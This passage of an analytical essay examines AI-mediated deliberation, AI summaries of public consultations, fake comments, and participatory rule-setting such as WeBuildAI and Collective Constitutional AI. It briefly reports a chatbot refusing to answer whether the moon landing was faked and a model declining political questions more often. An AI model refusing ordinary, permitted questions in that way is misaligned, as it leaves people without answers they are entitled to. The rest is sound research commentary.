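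The guarantee is limited because it protects only one member of the group. Once that person has a statement, the other 19 are too few to be guaranteed one of their own. A view that only 10% of people hold is not guaranteed a place on a list of five. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds that a list can meet the guarantee and still contain near-duplicates, which take places that could have gone to other views.

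The proof also assumes that the model can predict perfectly how anyone would rate any statement, and can find the best one among all possible statements. No real model can do this, so the researchers tested how close they could get. They collected opinions on abortion from 100 Americans, produced five statements and showed them to another 100. When each of these people was matched to one of the statements, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive because a single consensus statement on abortion would probably be vague or unacceptable to many. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the theory to models that make errors and presents a working system called PROSE.

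### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Many critics of the Habermas Machine think it has the wrong objective. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the political theorist Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues more broadly that if people's values really conflict, democracy has to manage the conflict and let the losers try again, whereas an AI system has to optimise for something.

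DeepMind's researchers replied in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), first presented in April 2025. They say "common ground" can include a clear account of a disagreement, such as a statement that the group accepts one point but is split on another. People may endorse such a statement because it is fair, even if they don't agree with all of it. This is a reasonable answer about the output, but the machine selects whatever it predicts people will rank highly, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people's wish to be validated and avoid conflict can work against honest deliberation. An organiser who wants disagreements on the record should ask for them explicitly, or use a list.

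Another objection is that the participants never address each other. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that trust, empathy and respect develop through the awkward parts of a conversation, which the machine removes. He adds that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to think better of one another. The designers concede that people may lose something by not meeting, but participants can be frank without worrying about how others will react, and many more people can take part. Which matters more depends on the purpose. Neighbours who must go on living together after a dispute probably need to talk, whereas 10,000 people commenting on a pension reform would not have met anyway.

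The designers present this as a possible way around a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, which is that a process can hardly combine mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality. An election has mass participation and equality but little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates carefully but has room for few people. An AI mediator could handle many more participants, give each predicted ranking the same weight and perhaps supply reliable information. So far the experiments support only part of this, because the groups were small and the machine supplied no information. Equal weighting also doesn't treat people equally if the model predicts some people's preferences less accurately, which the designers acknowledge could happen to people who write in non-standard English.

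They also admit that people will find it hard to check a statement that draws on 1,000 opinions. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings, and building large agreements out of small ones. For example, 1,000 residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in groups of ten, and then merge the ten results into one. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their view disappeared.

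This would make the process easier to inspect, but it could be worse for scattered minorities. Suppose 100 residents share a concern and sit one to a table of ten. If the model drops the concern at every table as a minor point, it won't appear in the next round, although a tenth of the residents raised it. If the same 100 people filled ten tables of their own, their concern would feature in ten statements. Organisers would need to keep a count of the points the model left out at each table.

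### Do AI summaries drop minority views?

Governments are more likely to use language models to summarise consultations than to mediate them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise opinions. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans each to give an opinion and say whether they thought most people would disagree with it. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each model's summary represented each opinion.

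All the models represented people who said they held minority views less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions, such as the idea that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and most models represented these less well too. When the researchers picked people at random, the gap almost vanished. The self-described minority and the people with unusual opinions were mostly different people, and some who felt alone in their views had written fairly ordinary answers that expressed a lot of doubt. Models may therefore represent people who sound unsure less well, as well as people with rare opinions.

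These gaps are small, and the scores came from another model, trained on ratings from 3,600 people. Its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with those of another 900 people. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than their exact size. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### How Canada summarised 64,600 answers

In 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on its national AI strategy. It asked 26 questions and received more than 64,600 answers from 11,383 people. The industry department used several language models to sort the answers into categories, with a target of at least 90% accuracy. Staff reviewed the work at several stages. The department then used the sorted answers to draft a public report called "What We Heard".

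The staff review was a sensible check, but an overall accuracy target does little to protect minority views. If 5% of respondents share a view and the software misfiles all of their answers, it can still be 95% accurate. The department would need to measure accuracy separately for each kind of opinion.

The government also published the answers, so outsiders could audit the summaries. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared about 2,500 English answers on education and 2,750 on trust with the six-sentence official summary of each topic. Software scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the average. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of respondents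 on education and 15.3% on trust.

Those two headline figures mean very little, because even an excellent summary could produce them. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average. The differences between groups of similar answers are more informative.

| Topic and group of answers | People | Classed as excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Education: criticism of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
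| Education: opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education: scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education: workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust: distrust of technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust: trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust: rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust: building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The two worst-covered groups were strongly critical, and the two best-covered ones fitted the government's plans. The table also contains exceptions to this pattern, which Mahajan calls "unambiguous". The summary covered sceptics of AI in education almost completely, while half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, even though the trust summary began with transparency. The measure also can't distinguish leaving a view out from stating it in general terms. If someone writes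 that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the score falls even though the summary makes a milder version of the point.

The audit found some examples of that softening, which is itself a loss. Of 20 ideas that appeared in both the answers and the education summary, five were weaker in the summary. For example, officials reported that people valued critical thinking "over narrow technical training", whereas the people who gave the closest answers wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI. People who wrote short answers also tended to be less well covered.

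Mahajan found that six randomly chosen answers would have been closer to the average respondent than the official summaries were. Some of this gap may arise because members of the public write more like one another than like civil servants. The audit also doesn't show whether the models or the officials were responsible. The department used AI to sort the answers, but people who then draft a short report may prefer constructive suggestions to outright rejection whether or not AI is involved.

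A fair test would have human analysts and a language model summarise the same answers, then compare the summaries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can preserve minority positions that would otherwise disappear, citing tools such as those behind Engaged California, a state programme that first consulted residents on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. This is plausible where the alternative is an official skimming a few hundred answers. It is also easy to ask a model for a second document listing the strongest objections and how many people raised each one.

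### Noveck's five requirements

Beth Noveck, who studies how governments involve the public, writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that AI has made it easy to listen to the public, so the harder question is whether governments know how to do it well. She sets five requirements for AI-assisted listening, and an outsider could check whether each is met.

| Requirement | A possible check |
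|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | Show a random sample of participants the summary and ask whether it states their view correctly |
| Preservation of plurality and disagreement | Pick some rare opinions before the model runs, then look for them in the summary |
| Traceability to the evidence | Link every sentence to the answers behind it, and have people read a sample of the links |
| Contestability by the people represented | Count how many participants asked for a correction and how many got one |
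| A clear connection to decisions | Publish the plan before the consultation, then record what changed and why |

Mahajan could examine the first two requirements because Canada published the answers, and Mahajan's free audit tool can also create pages where participants check whether a summary represented them. The last requirement is the hardest because no software can meet it. A government can summarise every objection perfectly and still proceed as planned. Noveck warns that consultation without any link to action breeds cynicism. Cheaper summaries could make that worse by letting governments hold more consultations they don't intend to use.

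### Comments from people who never wrote them

Even a faithful summary of comments won't show what a group thinks if the comments are fake. People can forge comments on a huge scale without language models. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 American plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent millions of them in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. But many of those comments reused the same phrases, which helped investigators spot them.

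Language models remove that clue. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A program submitted them to the federal website over four days, and they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. When Weiss asked people to tell the fake comments from real ones, they did no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew the comments. The model was primitive by today's standards, so the same experiment would now be easier.

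Using AI to write a comment isn't fraud in itself. A tenant who struggles with official language may use a chatbot to explain a real problem with a landlord, and the agency learns more as a result. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) is concerned with organised use, where political players and advocacy groups use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Software that detects AI writing can't establish whether a real person agreed to the message, which is what matters.

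Filters for duplicates won't help much either. Mahajan's filter removed two answers on each topic in the Canadian data, but it could catch only texts that used nearly the same words. An agency could email a random sample of commenters to ask whether they sent the comment. It could also require proof of identity, but that would deter some people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Another option is to stop treating the number of comments as a measure of support. A good argument is useful to an agency even if a machine wrote it, but 10,000 copies add nothing. To find out how many people agree, the agency needs to survey a random sample of the public.

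### Simulated citizens

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on behalf of individuals, with their consent. The reasoning is that systems like the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A representative could follow a hundred local issues for a nurse who works nights and would otherwise have no part in any of them. Simulated participants also make it easy to find a confusing question before real people see it.

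Existing systems rely on simulation to different degrees. The Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings to make a shortlist, but people then vote on that shortlist. In generative social choice, the predictions determine the final list. Dropping the real participants entirely would remove the people who could notice a mistake.

Even a fairly accurate simulation can get a close decision wrong. Suppose 48% of residents support a proposal and 52% oppose it. A model predicts supporters' votes correctly 95% of the time and opponents' votes 85% of the time, or about 90% overall. It will correctly count 45.6% of residents as supporters, wrongly count another 7.8% as supporters, and report 53.4% in favour. Simulating more voters won't fix this, because the model mistakes opponents for supporters more often than the reverse. The tests of AI summaries suggest that a model is most likely to misjudge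 people with unusual views.

Even an accurate prediction of someone's opinion is based on what they have already said, whereas deliberation is meant to let people change their minds when they hear something new. A model can simulate a change of mind, but the person hasn't had one and may not accept the result. The operator could also shift thousands of simulated opinions at once by updating the model. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions and using them to improve informal public debate. That is a sound rule for simulated votes. An AI representative that needs its owner's approval before each vote would be less objectionable, but a careful owner would have to read the arguments first, which is the work the representative was meant to save.

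## Who gets to write the rules an algorithm follows?

Software that votes on people's behalf had a small early trial at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other non-profit to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and tended to pick organisations that came easily to mind. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

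The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more fairly, but somebody had to decide what counted as fair. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers' time but favours wealthier areas, where donors are often located. Sending it to the poorest areas can mean longer drives. An operator or its engineers would normally settle this trade-off, but in *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked the people involved to settle it.

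### Models that vote on food deliveries

1. Each participant compares 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and says which should get a donation. The recipients differ in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and other factors.
2. Software looks for the weights that best reproduce these answers. It scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results, so a person who cares most about distance gets a model that gives travel time a heavy weight.
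3. The participant also writes a scoring rule by hand, can answer more comparisons, and then picks whichever of the two models represents them better.
4. When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the possible recipients. With *m* recipients, each vote gives *m* − *k* points to the one in position *k*. This is the Borda rule, and the totals produce the final ranking.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with how each group of participants ranked them, and makes the decision.

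The Borda rule favours options that many people find acceptable. Suppose 46 votes rank three pantries A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and the last 24 rank them C, B, A. Pantry A has the most first places but only 92 points. B gets 130 and wins.

Participants wanted some groups to have more say than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Staff got the most because participants thought they knew the whole operation. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each of the eight recipient organisations.

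The study began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. All but one of the people were white. Fifteen finished, and the eight who left early never reached the step of checking their model's choices against their own, although their models' votes still counted. People who eat the donated food had no vote. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study at the charity by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, had interviewed some of them. This study left recipients out because they generally didn't know how the service worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Pantry staff spoke for them instead.

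### Who would have received the food

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
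| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but in the simulation the drives got shorter. The simulation included only some of the limits that dispatchers work under, so the real gains might have been smaller. It also can't show that participation improved the algorithm, because choosing recipients at random would have brought the Gini index down to 32, and the researchers didn't test a rule that engineers had written alone. Participation did add a reason for accepting this particular balance between need and distance.

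Participants mostly understood their own models and trusted the result. All said including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and one volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly". But the participants had chosen to take part and were talking to the people who had built the system with them, and one donor trusted the algorithm because he had come to trust the researchers. Seeing the other groups' models could also reduce trust. One volunteer thought better of the algorithm than of the charity after learning that the charity's staff gave less weight to poverty and food access than she did.

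The way the researchers asked the questions affected the answers. One staff member thought about daily operations and favoured short drives when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poor areas when she wrote rules. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she considered it more practical. A recipient's representative preferred his handwritten rule because he thought policy should come from stated principles, although the rule matched 76% of his new answers and the learned model matched 90%. Whoever designs the questionnaire therefore has some influence over the algorithm's objective, even if participants answer freely.

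412 Food Rescue now uses software that suggests recipients. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a page by the software's maker, Food Rescue Hero, says the software helps staff send donations to newer or underserved organisations. The company's *People Over Algorithms* says the suggestions depend on several factors, including the time since an organisation's last donation. Neither page mentions models that vote on participants' behalf. The charity still aims to spread food more evenly, but there is no sign that control over the objective is still shared.

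If the same majority wins the vote on every delivery, a minority can lose every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which cites WeBuildAI, proposes a ranking rule meant to make a series of decisions proportional. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues have since worked with 412 Food Rescue on a language model that sorts volunteers' feedback. This feedback can alert staff to a problem, but it gives volunteers less influence than a share of the vote.

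### A payout rule trained to win votes

People's judgements went into the charity's algorithm. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a computer designed the rule and people then voted on it. The team, mostly from DeepMind, used an online game for groups of four. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller number, except in one version where all four get 10. Everyone decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a "referee" shares it out.

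Each coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but if the referee always splits the fund equally among the four players, only 0.4 returns to the contributor. Contributors therefore lose money even though the group gains, and contributions decline over time. Political philosophers have suggested other ways to share the money. Suppose the richer player gives 5 coins out of 10, one poorer player gives 4 out of 4, and the other two each give 1 out of 4. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

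| Rule | Gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 1 of 4 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| In proportion to the fraction given ("liberal egalitarian") | 4.4 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier players. They then trained another network on these simulated players to find the payout rule that would win the most votes. New human players played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, without knowing which was which, and voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds.

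| Rival | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their winnings | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the winning rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they give, which favours poorer players who are generous. But anyone who gives less than about half of their coins gets almost nothing, as the last two players in the example would.

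The victory over the 61 human referees is less impressive because they had practised for about an hour on a few games, while the network had trained on roughly ten million simulated ones. The narrow win over the existing liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequally the players started. When everyone started with 10 coins, the AI-designed rule got 64.5% of the votes. In the two most unequal settings it got 47.4%, too close to half to show a clear advantage for either rule.

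### What a readable rule and a won vote show

Koster and colleagues made the rule readable by giving the network no memory. Its only inputs were how many coins each player had and gave in the current round, so it couldn't reward or penalise players for what they did in earlier rounds. It also treated all four seats alike. The researchers could then draw the rule as a coloured map, with the richer player's contribution on one axis, the poorer players' average contribution on the other, and the colour showing who got the money. The map leaves out differences among the three poorer players, but it is much easier to check than a rule that depends on ten rounds of history.

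The players never saw this map and had to work out the rule from their payouts, so the rule was easier to read for the researchers than for the people it governed. Players did call it more predictable than the rule trained on purely self-interested simulations, and the researchers could easily have shown them the map before the vote.

The vote is good evidence of what players preferred, because they had played under both rules and voted with money at stake. Most people voting on two tax plans haven't lived under both. Players voted mainly out of self-interest, since the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would leave them better off. But a rule can't win simply by taking from the rich player. The network trained on self-interested simulations came close to this, and the rich player stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off.

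Legitimacy requires more than a preference for one of two options. The researchers chose the game, the voters and the rival rules. Players couldn't propose a third rule or amend the one they liked, for instance by lowering the point at which payouts begin. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed to win a majority may treat the losing minority badly, and they suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the objective. They also reject "AI government" and say that elected people should decide whether to adopt any such rule. If a legislature debated and amended the rule, and could repeal it, the rule's legitimacy would come from that process, and the experiment would be useful evidence for the debate. Some of the researchers later worked on the Habermas Machine, which lets participants criticise the result.

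### A thousand Americans write principles for a chatbot

Language models need far broader rules than a coin game does. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". A model uses them to judge pairs of possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers using such a list more transparent than training on the unexplained choices of hired raters. People can read and debate the list, but the company still writes it.

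In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution, a set of rules for how a chatbot should behave. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on proposed rules, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

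About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of warning against bad behaviour. Members of the public mostly used their own words, whereas Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

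The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, whereas the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined political questions more often.

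These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle. This is a serious gap for the public, because people who win a vote on a principle can't tell whether the model follows it.

### The editors of the public's constitution

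The research team made most of the choices that turned the public's statements into the finished list. It wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. It cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that couldn't be implemented by training on principles, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. It also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The team published its data and had several people do the merging independently, so outsiders can check this work. Participants did not get to approve the final text.

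The most important choice was the cut-off for including statements. The team ranked statements by Polis's usual consensus score and took the highest-scoring ones until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of about 0.72. With two opinion groups, a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% support in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, but the threshold was much stricter than a majority, and a statement that 60% of participants supported could not pass. This strictness excluded questions on which Americans disagree, which are the ones where a company most needs some authority beyond its own opinion. The process also included no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues left that to the model and acknowledge that these conflicts need much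 more human input.

The exercise has had some influence on real products. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about the rules for its models and changed some of those rules afterwards. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept.

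### Participation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, described such participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to manage people's attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say, even if a consultation is polite and well attended. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a share in the decision.

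Mona Sloane and colleagues applied this criticism to AI in their 2020 paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look fair. They also note that many people already take part in AI by producing or labelling its data, often without pay or without knowing it, and gain no control over the result. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects described as participatory share no set of principles, so the label is a poor guide to how much power anyone gave up.

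One way to place the three experiments on the ladder is to ask who could reject, change or end the system.

| | Reject a result | Change the rule | Stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Dispatchers, and pantries that declined a delivery | Participants, for their own models during the study | The charity |
| Democratic AI | Players, by voting for the rival rule | The researchers | The researchers |
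| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, by voting against a statement | The researchers | Anthropic |

WeBuildAI came closest to partnership because the other groups' votes could together outweigh the staff's, although a dispatcher could still ignore the outcome. Collective Constitutional AI was a consultation with an unusually direct link to a working model. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had a similar role. The city accepted some of the council's changes to Smart Check but not its request to stop the project. The Democratic AI players were research subjects who chose between two options, and nobody had promised them a larger role.

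Refusal is especially hard once a model has learned from people's contributions. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 British choirs recorded songs for an AI training dataset. The choirs agreed to the training and had a data steward for the recordings, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to those models after the exhibition. Contributors can take a file out of an archive, but this doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, which "does not forget on request". Perry and colleagues want designers to treat refusal as a normal option from the start. *Power to the People?* (2022) similarly counts abstaining as a possible form of participation, so a low response rate may reflect a deliberate choice not to take part.

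### What organisers say in reply

People who run such projects answer that outsiders' knowledge improves a system even when those outsiders can't control it. In a small example from the food charity, a staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives learned from their models that many didn't. Young, in *Participatory AI*, argues that affected communities can direct technology towards problems they actually have. Huang and colleagues call their own work a small and imperfect part of what is needed, and warn against treating it as a substitute for public input into how AI companies are run.

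Some organisers are trying to move consultation closer to where decisions happen. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants community assemblies to inform local decisions and become part of international AI governance, including global talks. These assemblies could influence governments but wouldn't bind them. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

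These replies address the charge that consultation is useless, but not Arnstein's objection that the powerful remain free to ignore it. *The Right to AI* (2025), citing Arnstein, warns that repeated consultations without results tire people out. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of what people contributed, which would help them prove that an organisation had ignored them. That proof would be useful only if somebody could then make the organisation act.

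But giving participants more power isn't always better. The people in the charity's study chose to give its staff the largest share of the votes, and almost all of them wanted a dispatcher to make the final decision. That was reasonable, since they shared the charity's aims and could leave. The same deference is harder to justify toward a company that controls what millions of people read.

### Fifty-one citizens with a veto

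In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac proposes giving randomly chosen citizens legal power over the largest social networks and search engines. Each company would have a Citizen Board of Governance with 51 paid members, chosen by a balanced lottery, as for a citizens' assembly. Members would serve for three years, with a third of the seats changing every year.

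A board could freeze an algorithm that recommends or ranks content, veto a new one, or order a change. Its members would state the effects they wanted, commission a university, an institute or the company's own engineers to produce them, and check the results, so they wouldn't need to write code. The company would have to cooperate. If experts disagreed about whether an algorithm discriminated, the board could make them debate each other in public. Campaign groups with enough signatures could send representatives to the hearings that set the board's agenda.

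Aytac doesn't want governments to write these rules, because politicians would then control the channels through which voters hear about them. Voluntary councils are too weak, since a company can ignore their advice. Splitting up the platforms would spread power, but it would also divide the large shared audience that makes them useful for public debate.

The obvious objection is that nobody elected these 51 people. Aytac replies that nobody elected the companies' managers either, so the boards would take power from unaccountable executives, not from parliaments. The boards would have to justify their decisions in public, and courts could overturn any that unacceptably restricted free speech, discriminated against a protected group or had no real connection to democratic debate. This is a good answer to defenders of the present arrangement, but a less convincing reason to prefer the boards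 to an elected regulator with narrow powers, which voters could at least punish indirectly.

The boards' small size is another weakness. If organisers drew 51 people purely at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have no member about 7% of the time. Quotas can prevent this for the groups organisers think of, but 26 members could still decide what a whole country sees. Each board would also work within one country, so a global platform could receive contradictory orders from several of them.

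On Arnstein's ladder this would be delegated power, well above anything in the three experiments. Citizens could reject, amend or stop an algorithm, even against the company's wishes. Aytac concedes that binding powers make the plan more utopian than voluntary councils. Parliaments would have to change company law to create the boards. The ten largest parties would each appoint one of the experts who train and advise the members. A later parliament could abolish the boards, and would have a motive to do so if they made scandals about the governing party easier to find.
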